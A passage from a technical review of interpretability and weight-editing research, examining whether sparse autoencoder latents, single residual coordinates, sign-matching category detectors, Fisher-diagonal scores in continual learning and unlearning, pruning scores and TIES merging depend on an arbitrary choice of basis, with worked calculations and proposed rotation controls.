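The ring of weekdays, the best-known manifold, may be less continuous than it looks. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) fitted a smooth ring through the seven weekday positions in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B and moved the activation around it at constant speed. The model's behaviour barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Small disturbances also had the least effect near the seven days, and these insensitive regions stretched outwards from the centre like spokes. Steering close to the output produced smoother changes, which may be why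 earlier work saw a continuous ring.

Gupta and colleagues then looked for something that might occupy the gaps between weekdays. Engels and colleagues had reported that the time of day shifts a weekday's position towards its neighbours. Gupta and colleagues found the shift too, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while adjacent days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. An irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy" shifted the position by a similar amount. Moving the position along the ring had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, but moving it off the ring, along a direction related to the time of day, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

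A single latent can represent a spoke, because a spoke is a direction along which strength varies. Using one latent per weekday is therefore more reasonable than it would be if the weekdays formed a continuous circle. A list of seven separate latents would still omit the order of the days, which depends on the angles between their directions. The result may not apply to years or colours, which have many more values.

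### Interpretable latents in random networks

High interpretability scores are weak evidence that an SAE has found what a model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described each latent based on the examples that activated it most strongly, then used the description to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a text activated the latent.

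In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers. In a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores were near chance. This suggests that a network can score well simply by representing the same token consistently, which it does without training. Smaller models showed a clearer gap between the trained and random versions.

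The automatic descriptions could also make simple latents seem more abstract than they were. In one random model, a latent's top examples all contained the token "Stark", as in Tony Stark and Starkville, but its description referred to people or entities with authority over something.

Heap and colleagues did find differences between trained and random models when they measured how widely each SAE latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, while latents in random models usually stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The paper also cites earlier work on chess-playing transformers, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. In a sharper test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2 and found that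 the latents could still get high interpretability scores, but very few recurred across seeds.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. In one version for Gemma 2 2B, the decoder directions were random and stayed fixed during training. This version explained much less variance than a normal SAE (58 against 85 percent for the JumpReLU type). But for the BatchTopK type, the single latent that best predicted a given concept was as accurate as in a normal SAE, at 0.70. Among more than 70,000 latents, some will match a concept by chance.

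Another version nearly matched trained SAEs on every measure, although its decoder directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. This constraint is loose, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature, whereas two unrelated directions in that model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The version with fully frozen directions is therefore the more convincing baseline.

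Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common features. JumpReLU was one of those three, even though it was more stable than TopK in GPT-2, so a dictionary can be reproducible without being correct. The task is also hard because 20 random features in 100 dimensions add an error of about 0.45 to the reading of any other feature. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method.

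### Ablating or steering one latent

To ablate latent i, a researcher subtracts its contribution from the activation:

x′ = x − f_i d_i

This edit doesn't depend on the native axes, but it still intervenes on a single unit. If the "lion" latent has absorbed the letter L, the letter latent doesn't activate on "lion", so subtracting it changes nothing. The researcher might conclude that the model doesn't use the word's first letter. If base64 text has split into three latents, ablating one leaves the other two. In both cases, the lack of an effect reflects how the dictionary divides up features more than how the model works.

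A large effect from intervening on a latent can also mislead. Ablating a "blue square" latent removes both colour and shape. When features are in superposition, subtracting one direction also changes the readings of overlapping features. Steering adds αd_i, which can push the activation off a curved set of normal values, as in the weekday example. Bhalla and colleagues think this is one reason steering with single latents is often unreliable.

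Editing many latents at once avoids some of these problems, but success is weaker evidence about any one latent. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' tests, a learned mask chose which latents to copy from one input to another, for instance to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about the language spoken in Paris. Trained BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74, and SAEs with frozen random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. Training the directions helped, but a learned mask over random ones still achieved most of the score. Frozen SAEs are therefore a useful baseline for editing experiments, just as random directions are for steering. MLP neurons are also worth comparing with SAEs, since they gave circuits about as small as SAE latents did.

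Latents matched by direction can still have different effects when ablated. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compared these effects in DINOv2, a vision transformer, and found that the share of matched pairs whose ablations had similar effects on the output rose from layer 6 to layer 11. The paper recommends that studies report this share alongside the number of pairs with high decoder cosine similarity.

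### Comparing dictionaries across models

Comparing the decoder directions of two SAEs makes sense if they were trained on the same layer of the same model, because they share a basis, but it generally doesn't if they were trained on different models. Like a steering vector, a latent's direction d becomes Rd in a copy of the model whose residual stream has been rotated by R. If R is a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the cosine between d and Rd is typically about 0.04, even though the two latents are active on exactly the same inputs.

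A high cosine between decoder directions can also be misleading. In McCann's comparison of Pythia models, shared starting weights could explain the similarity. Korznikov and colleagues observed that decoder directions stay near their initial values while the loss falls. Paulo and Belrose report that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, started from the same random seed, and they suspect that this helped another group find matching latents in adjacent layers.

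Comparing which inputs activate each latent is safer than comparing the latents' directions, because latent activations on a shared set of inputs don't depend on either model's basis. To compare a direction d from the first dictionary with those in the second, a researcher should first fit a matrix R that maps the first model's activations to the second's, and then use Rd in place of d. The SAEs should also start from different random weights.

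Comparisons between layers of one model are less risky, since the skip connections give all layers a common basis, but a concept's direction might still change with depth. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained a single SAE on the residual stream at every layer. For any one token, a latent was often active at only one layer, which varied between tokens, though they had expected latents to stay active after switching on. To test whether changing directions caused this, they applied a separate learned linear map to each layer's activations before the encoder. The maps didn't clearly increase the number of layers at which latents were active, so changes of basis that such maps can correct don't seem to explain the pattern.

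## Reading and editing single residual coordinates

Some methods don't look for directions at all and work on residual coordinates as the network stores them. Most of their edits multiply a chosen set of coordinates, S, by a factor c:

h′ = h + (c − 1)P_S h

P_S h is h with every coordinate outside S set to zero. Setting c = 2 doubles the coordinates in S, c = 0 ablates them, and c = −1 flips their signs.

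Scaling one coordinate usually does very little. In a residual stream with 2,560 coordinates, a feature along a random direction has about 1/2,560 of its squared length on each axis, so doubling one coordinate strengthens the feature by about 0.04 percent. Editing a single coordinate can only work if the feature lies close to a native axis. Otherwise, the researcher has to change many coordinates at once.

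### Keeping the largest entries of a steering vector

A steering vector normally has a nonzero entry for every coordinate, and top-k sparsification keeps only the k largest. Even if the sparsified vector still works, the behaviour does not necessarily lie along a few native axes.

But vectors with some entries set to zero also work when the axes are arbitrary. The entries of a random direction look like Gaussian samples, and the 20 percent with the largest absolute values hold 65 percent of the squared length. A vector that keeps only those entries has a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the original. Dropping 40 percent of the entries at random leaves a cosine similarity of about 0.77.

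*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) reports that in four models, 51 to 54 percent of a steering vector's entries held 95 percent of its squared length. These entries alone steered about as well as the full vector, which the researchers took as a sign of a privileged basis. However, a Gaussian vector needs only slightly more of its entries, about 55 percent, to reach the same share.

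The rotation test is inconclusive because it rotated the steering vector but not the activations. In thousands of dimensions, a vector is nearly perpendicular to a random rotation of itself, so the rotated vector would probably have failed even if all its entries had been kept. A fair test would rotate the activations too.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) report a result in *What Drives Representation Steering?* that is harder to explain if the axes are arbitrary. In three models, their steering vectors kept most of their effect after losing about 40 percent of their entries at random, which is unsurprising because the reduced vector still has a cosine of about 0.77 with the original. But when they selected entries by how strongly the output responded to each one, they could drop 85 to 96 percent of them. In one model, 9 of 3,072 entries worked almost as well as the full vector on one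 test set. In a Gaussian vector of that size, the nine largest entries would hold only about 3 percent of the squared length.

Some native coordinates therefore seem unusually influential in that model. They could be outlier coordinates, which can dominate a top-k selection without representing the behaviour. Repeating the selection in a rotated basis would show how much the result depends on the native axes, but Cheng and colleagues didn't do this.

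*SAE-SSV* (2025) applies the same kind of selection to SAE latents. It trains a steering vector that is nonzero only for a chosen set of latents, then decodes the result back into the residual stream, so it relies on the dictionary's axes instead of the native ones.

### Why single channels work in image generators

Editing one number at a time works well in StyleGAN, a family of networks that generate images. *StyleSpace Analysis* (2020) examined its style channels, the numbers that control how the generator draws each image. Many channels visibly affected only one small region, and each attribute typically depended on only a few channels.

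This comes close to the ideal that the paper takes from earlier work, in which each channel controls one attribute and each attribute depends on one channel. A code can meet the first condition without the second. If two channels control only hair colour, each has a single role, but editing one gives a researcher only partial control over hair colour.

Each style channel scales a single feature map inside the generator, and a nonlinearity then acts on each map separately. In this respect, a style channel is more like an MLP neuron than a residual coordinate. The gains in a transformer's normalisation layers also scale coordinates one by one, but they are fixed, so the next matrix can absorb them. It can't absorb style values because they change with every image. This architecture encourages the generator to learn to use channels as units, but doesn't guarantee that a channel will control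 something a person can name.

### Reading categories from signs

Nalagatla, in *Bag of Dims*, argues that residual coordinates are readable one at a time after all. Nalagatla, a researcher at Amazon Web Services, treats each coordinate as an independent register whose sign holds the content and whose magnitude holds the confidence. The method needs no training:

1. Run every token in the vocabulary through the model on its own, and record the sign of each residual coordinate at one layer.
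2. Choose 50 tokens that belong to a category, such as animals. For each coordinate, compute p₊, the share of these tokens with a positive value, and p₋, the same share for the rest of the vocabulary.
3. Give the coordinate a score of (1 + |p₊ − p₋|)/2. Keep the coordinates that score at least 0.75, and record which sign the category usually has.
4. Score any other token by the share of the kept coordinates that have the expected sign.

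A coordinate that is positive for 90 percent of animals and 30 percent of other tokens scores 0.80. A coordinate that is positive for exactly half of the vocabulary can't score above 0.75, so the cutoff favours coordinates on which most tokens have one sign and the category has the other.

Nalagatla tested 175 categories in four language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The combined patterns had an average AUC of 0.97 to 0.99. AUC is the probability that a random member of the category scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance. The patterns also worked in running text, with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.86 in three of the models. They could also respond to context. The word "train" matched the vehicle pattern on 93 percent of its coordinates when it meant a vehicle, and on 45 percent in "train the network".

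To test whether these signs affect the output, Nalagatla flipped them while the model ran. For 18 of 20 model-category pairs, this lowered the average logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of the category's tokens by about 5 to 24. The two exceptions were animals in Mistral 7B and countries in Qwen3-32B.

The paper includes an unusually thorough set of controls:

| Control | Result | What it rules out |
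|---|---|---|
| Models with random weights | The best coordinate scored only 0.60 to 0.68 on average, and at most 11 categories reached the cutoff | The architecture alone produces the patterns |
| 100 random sets of 50 tokens | Every real category beat at least 95 percent of them | The best of thousands of coordinates is merely lucky |
| Random or shuffled output weights for MLP neurons | No neuron matched more than 70 percent of a pattern's signs, whereas trained neurons did so for 3 to 88 of 1,500 patterns | Neurons match the patterns by chance |
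| Flipping equally many random coordinates | Logits fell by at most 4.3 | Any flip of this many coordinates has the same effect |
| Flipping another category's coordinates, except shared ones | Logits fell by at most 3.5 | Any learned pattern has the same effect |

All of these controls use the native basis. *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026), a later version with two more authors, also uses the native basis and raises the AUC to between 0.995 and 1.000. It cites Elhage, Lasenby and Olah as evidence that the residual stream is aligned with its axes, but the kurtosis test in that earlier work doesn't show that any coordinate represents a concept.

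### Sign matching in a random basis

Neither paper discusses how well sign matching would work if the axes were arbitrary. The following calculation, which isn't from either paper, suggests it would work very well.

Take two vectors at an angle θ and a random axis. The vectors have coordinates of opposite sign on this axis only if the plane perpendicular to it passes between them. This happens with probability θ/π, so in a random basis the expected share of matching signs is

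1 − θ/π

In a random basis, two vectors 60 degrees apart have the same sign on 67 percent of their coordinates on average. With 2,560 coordinates, the standard deviation is only about 1 percentage point, so counting matching signs gives a precise estimate of the angle whichever random basis one uses.

A weak resemblance can be enough to detect a category. If animal tokens lie 80 degrees from the category's average direction, their signs match that direction's on about 56 percent of coordinates, compared with 50 percent for an unrelated token at 90 degrees. This gap is more than five standard deviations, even though the cosine is only 0.17.

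Nalagatla and colleagues' own toy experiment supports this explanation. Nothing in the toy model of superposition favours the native axes, but sign matching still identified 23 of the 24 features that one such model stored in 20 dimensions. In all five configurations tested, sign matching detected as many features as projecting onto each feature's true direction. The experiment is the closest either paper comes to a rotation control, and it shows that sign matching can succeed without special axes.

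The method also worked about equally well on MLP neurons and residual coordinates, and it found the categories in value vectors too. Only the neurons' axes matter to the computation, so a test that gives similar results in all three spaces probably isn't measuring whether the axes matter.

Nalagatla also argues that signs alone preserve the model's predictions. When Nalagatla set every magnitude in the final vector to 1, the model's original top prediction stayed among the top five tokens for 60 to 93 percent of prompts. Shuffling the signs reduced that share to zero. But if a vector's coordinates are roughly Gaussian, as they are in most rotated bases, the vector of their signs has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the original. Shuffling the signs produces an unrelated direction, so it would destroy the predictions in any basis.

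Keeping only the 800 largest coordinates improved the sign-only predictions, which Nalagatla took to mean that small coordinates are noise. With 2,560 Gaussian coordinates, this selection would raise the sign vector's cosine with the original vector from 0.80 to 0.86, so the improvement could occur without special axes. With 5,120, it would lower the cosine to 0.74, yet the model with that many coordinates improved from 59.5 to 77 percent accuracy. Its native coordinates probably have heavier tails than a Gaussian, which would make them special in the statistical sense.

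### What the probe comparisons test

Nalagatla also trained a logistic regression probe for each category. The probes' average AUC was 0.9997, compared with 0.9814 for sign matching, and Nalagatla concluded that learning a rotation "buys almost nothing". The gain of 0.018 is larger than it looks because both scores are near the maximum. In a vocabulary of 248,000 tokens, an average category member would rank below about 4,600 unrelated tokens with sign matching and about 75 with the probe.

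A small gain from logistic regression over sign matching wouldn't show axis alignment. Logistic regression computes w·h, where w can point in any direction, and sign matching approximates such a readout in any basis. Similar scores therefore show that counting signs is a good approximation.

The same problem affects the comparison with an MLP with 128 hidden units, which did no better than logistic regression. Nalagatla interpreted this as evidence that combining coordinates is unnecessary, but logistic regression already combines them in a weighted sum. The MLP adds only nonlinear combinations, so the result shows that the categories are linearly readable, which would be equally true after a rotation.

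The probe's weights had the same signs as the category patterns on 99.9 percent of the coordinates compared, and on 91 to 98 percent in the later version, which compared more coordinates per category. This agreement doesn't imply axis alignment. For example, if formality lies along (0.71, 0.71), formal texts have higher values on both coordinates, and a probe gives both coordinates positive weights. The signs agree even though the direction is halfway between the two axes.

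The coordinates are nearly independent, but this does not make them special, because random axes can be nearly independent too. The mutual information between the signs of two coordinates, which measures how much one sign reveals about the other, averaged below 0.006 bits. A value of 0.001 bits corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.06. Two random axes would have about the same correlation if the activations varied equally along some 300 directions.

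### A sign flip as a push against a direction

The flipping experiment has a similar explanation, which is also not in either paper. Let S be the coordinates in a category's pattern that currently have the expected sign. Flipping them gives

h′ = h − 2P_S h

If u is the category's unit direction and a fraction q of u's squared length lies on S, this edit multiplies the category's own contribution to the readout u·h by 1 − 2q. The edit pushes h against u and somewhat disturbs everything else stored on those coordinates.

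The push is selective even in a random basis, because the method chooses coordinates on which the category differs most from other tokens. With 2,560 coordinates and Gaussian entries in u, flipping the coordinates where u is largest would have these effects:

| Coordinates flipped | What remains of the category's readout | What remains of an average unrelated readout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
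| 25 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 256 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| 512 | −0.30 | 0.60 |

The category's readout reaches zero at about 320 coordinates. Nalagatla found that single coordinates had no effect and that flips began to work only with sets of roughly 200 to 500. We would expect roughly this if the category's direction had no special relationship to the axes. However, the calculation predicts a gradual decline, so it explains why the sets must be large but not why the effect would switch on suddenly.

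It also explains why flipping random coordinates has less effect. Flipping 256 random coordinates would leave 80 percent of the category's readout, compared with 12 percent for the selected ones. Choosing the same number of random coordinates doesn't control for their relevance to u, or necessarily for the size of the edit.

One control forced the same coordinates towards their expected signs and had little effect on the logits. Nalagatla concluded that the sign, not the magnitude, causes the suppression. But Nalagatla also explains that the important coordinates already have the expected sign, so this control hardly changes the vector. A push of equal size in the opposite direction would be a fairer comparison.

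The depth of the edit matters for interpreting the result. In Qwen3-32B, sign flips had no effect at layer 48 of 64, where the categories were easy to read, but worked at layer 60. The largest drops came from Gemma 3-4B, where Nalagatla edited the output of the last layer. Only a normalisation step and the unembedding follow that layer, so the drops show how the unembedding uses the final vector, but they can't show that later layers compute with the signs. The results for Qwen 3.5-4B and Mistral 7B are more informative because eight layers follow the edit.

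In the later version, Nalagatla and colleagues also try to make models generate text about a chosen concept. They derive a pattern of signs from the unembedding and push the outputs of attention heads towards it, which produced fluent text about the concept in 60 to 77 percent of trials. The best coordinates for reading a concept were mostly not those that mattered for writing it. They infer that reading and writing use different coordinates, but two nearly perpendicular directions, one for reading and one for writing, would give the same result in any basis.

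The coordinates for a category also change between layers. Nalagatla reports an average overlap of 0.042 (shared coordinates divided by all coordinates in either set), about the level expected by chance. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of coordinates as registers, because skip connections give every layer the same axes. It also seems to conflict with Shone and Dunlap's finding that neurons write in an approximately fixed basis, unless only the accumulated total for a category changes between layers.

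### The missing rotation control

The existing controls show that training gives categories consistent directions, and that counting signs can find them without a trained probe. They also show that editing the matching coordinates late in the network lowers the right logits far more than editing random ones. Sign matching is therefore a detector that takes little compute, whether or not the axes are privileged.

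To test the claim about the axes, one would run a rotation control on the whole procedure, including the choice of coordinates. For a random rotation R, the corresponding flip, written in the native basis, is

h′ = h − 2RᵀP_S R h

where S is now a set of rotated coordinates. The two explanations predict different results:

| Measurement after rotation | If coordinates are separate registers | If signs only measure angles |
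|---|---|---|
| Score of the best single coordinate | Falls towards the level for random sets of tokens | Stays about the same |
| Number of coordinates needed to detect a category | Rises sharply | Stays about the same |
| Number of flips needed to suppress a category | Rises | Stays at a few hundred |

The AUC of the full pattern, the paper's main result, would be a poor test of whether the basis is privileged. Suppose a category shifts 40 of 2,560 coordinates by 1.5 standard deviations and doesn't affect the rest. After a random rotation, the typical shift is 0.19 standard deviations and the largest is about 0.66, so no single coordinate is a good detector any more. But the angles between tokens haven't changed, and counting signs over all 2,560 coordinates could still separate the category well.

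Outlier coordinates could also bias the comparison. In the first version of the paper, each token was the first in its sequence, where many models have massive activations. A rotation would spread these activations over every coordinate, which could give nearly every token the same signs and make sign matching fail for a reason unrelated to concepts. The experiment should therefore subtract the average vector before rotating, and do the same in the native basis. Most coordinates would then be positive for about half of the vocabulary, so the cutoff would have to be lower than 0.75 in both bases.

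Another control would subtract a multiple of u from the activation, scaled to the same length as the change made by the flip. If this lowered the logits just as much, flipping the signs of individual coordinates would have no advantage over an ordinary steering vector.

De Varda and colleagues found that native residual coordinates track linguistic features slightly better than rotated ones, so the best single coordinate would probably score a little lower after rotation. A large drop would be surprising, and would be much better evidence for the registers than anything in the two papers.

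## Axis assumptions about weights in pruning, unlearning and merging

Many pruning, unlearning and merging methods treat weights the way sign matching treats residual coordinates. They score each weight separately, then keep, shrink or delete it. But rotating the residual stream changes the weights without changing the outputs, so the same function can get different scores.

A weight in W_in connects a residual coordinate to an MLP neuron, and only the neuron is an architecturally special axis. A weight in a value matrix has no such axis at either end. The sum of squares of a neuron's incoming weights is safer to score than individual weights, because rotating the residual stream leaves it unchanged.

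### The diagonal Fisher approximation

Many methods measure a weight's importance with the Fisher information matrix F, the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of the model's output. A small change Δ to the weights shifts the model's predictions by about

½ ΔᵀFΔ

For a model with a billion weights, the full matrix would have 10¹⁸ entries, so most methods keep only the diagonal and use ½ Σ F_ii Δ_i², which ignores every interaction between weights.

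Suppose a model's output depends only on the sum of two weights, θ₁ + θ₂, and every entry of F is 1. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount has no effect, so the loss is flat along the diagonal (1, −1). The diagonal scores are 1 and 1, which makes both weights look important whichever way they move:

| Change to the weights | Actual shift in predictions | Diagonal estimate |
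|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The approximation overestimates the effect of a harmless change and underestimates the effect of a harmful one. With 1,000 such weights, its estimate of the effect of raising them all together would be 1,000 times too small. In the two-weight case, rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes F diagonal, with entries 2 and 0, and the estimate becomes exact.

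### Elastic weight consolidation, with and without rotation

Networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which slows learning on the weights that matter for old tasks. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

(λ/2) Σ F_ii (θ_i − θ*_i)²

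Here θ* is the weight vector after training on the old task. In the two-weight example, EWC would penalize a move along (1, −1) even if the new task required it and it didn't change the old task's loss.

*SLE-FNO* (2026) notes that continual-learning methods still widely use the Fisher diagonal. The diagonal can be a poor match for the full matrix. In one experiment in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026), the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.09, so the diagonal accounted for less than 1 percent of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. Even so, EWC reduced forgetting compared with ordinary training. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) found that the running average of squared gradients, which Adam already stores to rescale its updates, works slightly better in EWC than the Fisher diagonal. Both clearly beat a penalty that treats all weights alike, so scores for single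 weights contain useful information.

Liu, Masana and colleagues (2018), in *Rotate your Networks*, looked for axes that bring the Fisher matrix closer to diagonal. Rotating all of a network's weights together would usually change what it computes, so they rotated each layer's inputs and outputs instead. They computed the input rotation from the correlations between the layer's inputs, and the output rotation from the correlations between the gradients at its output. Two fixed extra layers undo these rotations, so the network's function and its neurons stay the same. In a small layer trained on handwritten digits, the diagonal's share of the Fisher matrix's energy rose from 40.8 to 74.4 percent.

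They then split each of four image datasets into two tasks and trained on one after the other:

| Dataset | Old task, EWC | Old task, rotated | New task, EWC | New task, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 85.8% | 91.6% | 92.8% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 23.5% | 30.2% | 51.5% | 54.7% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 42.3% | 53.3% | 48.6% | 45.2% |
| Stanford-40 (actions) | 44.3% | 52.3% | 58.4% | 52.6% |

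Average accuracy over both tasks rose by 2.1 to 5 points. For birds and actions, the rotated version learned the new task less well, so part of its advantage on the old task may come from a stronger penalty overall. The result on four successive Stanford-40 tasks is more convincing, because accuracy rose on every task and the average went from 23.0 to 37.2 percent. However, Liu and colleagues trained with Adam, whose updates also depend on the axes. Fine-tuning the rotated network without the penalty would have shown how much of the gain came from the optimizer.

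*Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan, 2026) uses the diagonal Fisher to protect a model's old skills. Its method, grafting, finetunes an earlier checkpoint on new data and adds a scaled version of the weight change to the finished model. To protect old skills, grafting can delete the entries of the change with the largest F_ii Δ_i², usually 1 percent or fewer. This could backfire in the two-weight example, where deleting one entry of the harmless change (1, −1) leaves (1, 0), which shifts the predictions. In practice the deletions helped, but a version based on K-FAC did better while removing less. K-FAC approximates each layer's Fisher matrix from the same two sets of correlations that Liu and colleagues used, so it keeps many of the interactions between weights.

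### Dampening weights to unlearn data

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, used diagonal scores to make a network forget part of its training data. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) computes each weight's importance to the data to be forgotten, F_forget, and to all the training data, F_all. If F_forget is more than α times F_all, it multiplies the weight by

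min(λ F_all / F_forget, 1)

With α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight that is 20 times as important to the forgotten data shrinks to a twentieth of its size, and one that is 5 times as important stays the same. The method relies on some weights being specialised for the forgotten data. In image classifiers, it was competitive with methods that retrain the network. *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2024) removed the need for labels by measuring how each weight affects the size of the output, but still scored weights one at a time.

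Specialisation can disappear when the axes change. Suppose a unit computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the gradient at its output has the same size for every input. The forgotten data makes up 1 percent of the total and has the input (1, 0), while the rest has (0, 1). The importance ratio is 100 for w₁ and 0 for w₂, so SSD shrinks w₁ to a hundredth of its size and leaves w₂ alone. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees and adjusting the weights to match keeps the outputs the same, but every input now has components of ±0.71 on both axes. Both ratios are then 1, so SSD changes neither weight.

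SSD could fail in this way on a language model whose residual stream has been rotated for quantization. It would run normally but might select no weights. If it selected none, the model would be unchanged, so a check of its general abilities would show no loss.

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, criticise diagonal approximations for ignoring interactions. Their method, K-FADE, raises the loss on the forgotten data by stepping along

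(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L_forget

where G measures how sensitive the model's predictions on other data are to its weights, and λ is a small damping constant. They estimate G with K-FAC. In the two-weight example, let G be the matrix of ones, λ = 0.1 and the forgetting gradient (1, 0). The full step points along (5.24, −4.76), close to the flat direction, while the diagonal version points along (1, 0). For the same effect on the forgotten data, to first order, the diagonal step disturbs the other predictions about 120 times as much.

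K-FADE gave better trade-offs between forgetting and general ability than earlier methods on two benchmarks, one about hazardous knowledge and one about fictitious authors. But Shone and Dunlap recovered many of the suppressed answers, which showed that better axes didn't guarantee deletion. Single-weight methods also remain in use. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) includes SSD and a one-step update with the diagonal Fisher among its baselines.

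### Pruning before and after a learned rotation

Pruning sets weights to zero to make a model smaller or faster. Three common methods remove the weights with the lowest scores:

| Method | Score of weight W_ij |
|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | \|W_ij\| |
| Wanda | \|W_ij\| × the overall size of input j |
| SparseGPT | W_ij² / (H⁻¹)_jj, where H = XXᵀ |

X holds the layer's inputs, so the SparseGPT score accounts for correlations between them. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones. All three methods still delete individual entries of a matrix written in the native basis.

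As with steering vectors, magnitude pruning can work even if the axes are arbitrary. In a matrix of Gaussian weights, the smallest half by magnitude holds only about 7 percent of the total squared size. But some axes are better for pruning than others. Deleting the smaller entry of the vector (3, 4) loses 36 percent of its squared length, but loses nothing if the vector is first rotated to (5, 0). Real matrices have thousands of rows that share one rotation, so no rotation can prevent this loss for all of them.

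Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DenoiseRotator*, learn rotations that concentrate importance in fewer weights. They treat squared importance scores as a probability distribution and minimise its entropy, which is low when a few entries dominate. The rotations preserve the total score, so they can only redistribute it. They act on the residual stream and the value vectors, not on MLP neurons. Perplexity after deleting half the weights fell in every case:

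| Method | Llama 3 70B, native axes | Llama 3 70B, rotated | Qwen2.5-72B, native axes | Qwen2.5-72B, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 2.86 | – | 3.88 | – |
| Magnitude | 10.58 | 7.00 | 734.04 | 5.37 |
| Wanda | 5.80 | 4.73 | 5.22 | 4.94 |
| SparseGPT | 5.99 | 4.61 | 4.94 | 4.78 |

The gain was larger when two of every four weights had to be zero, a stricter pattern that some hardware can run faster. For Llama 3 70B with SparseGPT, perplexity rose by 3.4 instead of 8.1. Gu and colleagues suggest that the rotation may also help here simply by shuffling important weights into different groups.

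Most of the benefit came early in training. In Llama 3 8B, 100 training steps lowered the entropy by 13 percent and raised average accuracy from 66.9 to 70.5 percent. Training for 2,000 steps improved perplexity a little more but lowered accuracy to 69.6 percent. Like SliceGPT, the method needs extra matrices in the skip connections, which added about 6.7 percent to the parameters and reduced the speed-up from 1.33 to 1.24 times.

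Quantization needs the opposite kind of rotation, one that spreads large values out. A basis that suits one form of compression can therefore be bad for another, which is a reason not to treat either basis as the model's natural one.

Work in 2026 has concentrated on deleting whole coordinates, where the choice of axes is harder to ignore. *WUSPruner* (2026) calls this kind of pruning "inherently basis-dependent" and chooses axes that minimise the error from the deletion, whereas SliceGPT chose the axes with the most variance. It works on small blocks to keep the computation manageable, and its gains held in models with up to 72 billion parameters. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* also accounts for how sensitive the model's output is to each removed direction, because a direction with little variance can still matter.

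### Merging models by sign votes

Model merging combines several finetuned versions of one model without further training. *TIES-Merging* (2023) starts from each version's weight change, τ = finetuned weights − original weights. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. Set the small entries of each τ to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and record the sign of the total.
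3. Average only the changes that have this sign.
4. Multiply the result by a constant and add it to the original weights.

The sign vote is meant to stop models from cancelling each other out, but whether two changes conflict depends on the axes. Suppose τ₁ = (2, 0) and τ₂ = (0, 1), and neither has entries small enough to trim. They don't conflict on either axis, so TIES returns (2, 1), which preserves both changes. After a 45-degree rotation, the changes become (1.41, 1.41) and (−0.71, 0.71), which have opposite signs on the first axis. TIES drops −0.71 there and averages the values on the second axis. Rotated back, the result is (1.75, −0.25), which slightly reverses the second model's change. Adding the two changes would give (2, 1) in either basis.

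TIES improved merged models in a range of settings, so voting on the sign of each weight's update can be useful in the native basis. Its success doesn't show that a disagreement in sign is evidence of a conflict between two skills. *Model Merging by Output-Space Projection* (2026) proves that the error of a merge depends on the basis used to combine the updates. Weight-by-weight merging is the special case that uses the native axes.

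Newer methods often take their axes from the singular vectors of the weight matrices, which rotate with the model. *CORAM* (2026) describes each finetuned matrix by how it rotates and stretches the original's singular vectors. But it first splits the matrices into groups of rows, which makes it partly dependent on the native axes where the rows correspond to residual coordinates. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) removes the part of each update that lies along the other updates' largest singular directions. The paper acknowledges that this measures overlap rather than conflict, and that no test has established whether the removed directions matter to the task whose update loses them.

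### Which scores change when the behaviour doesn't

Rescaling a ReLU neuron also preserves a model's outputs. Multiplying its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes the incoming weights' importance scores 10 times as high under magnitude pruning. The same rescaling divides their Fisher scores by 100, but SSD uses the ratio of two Fisher scores, so the factor cancels.

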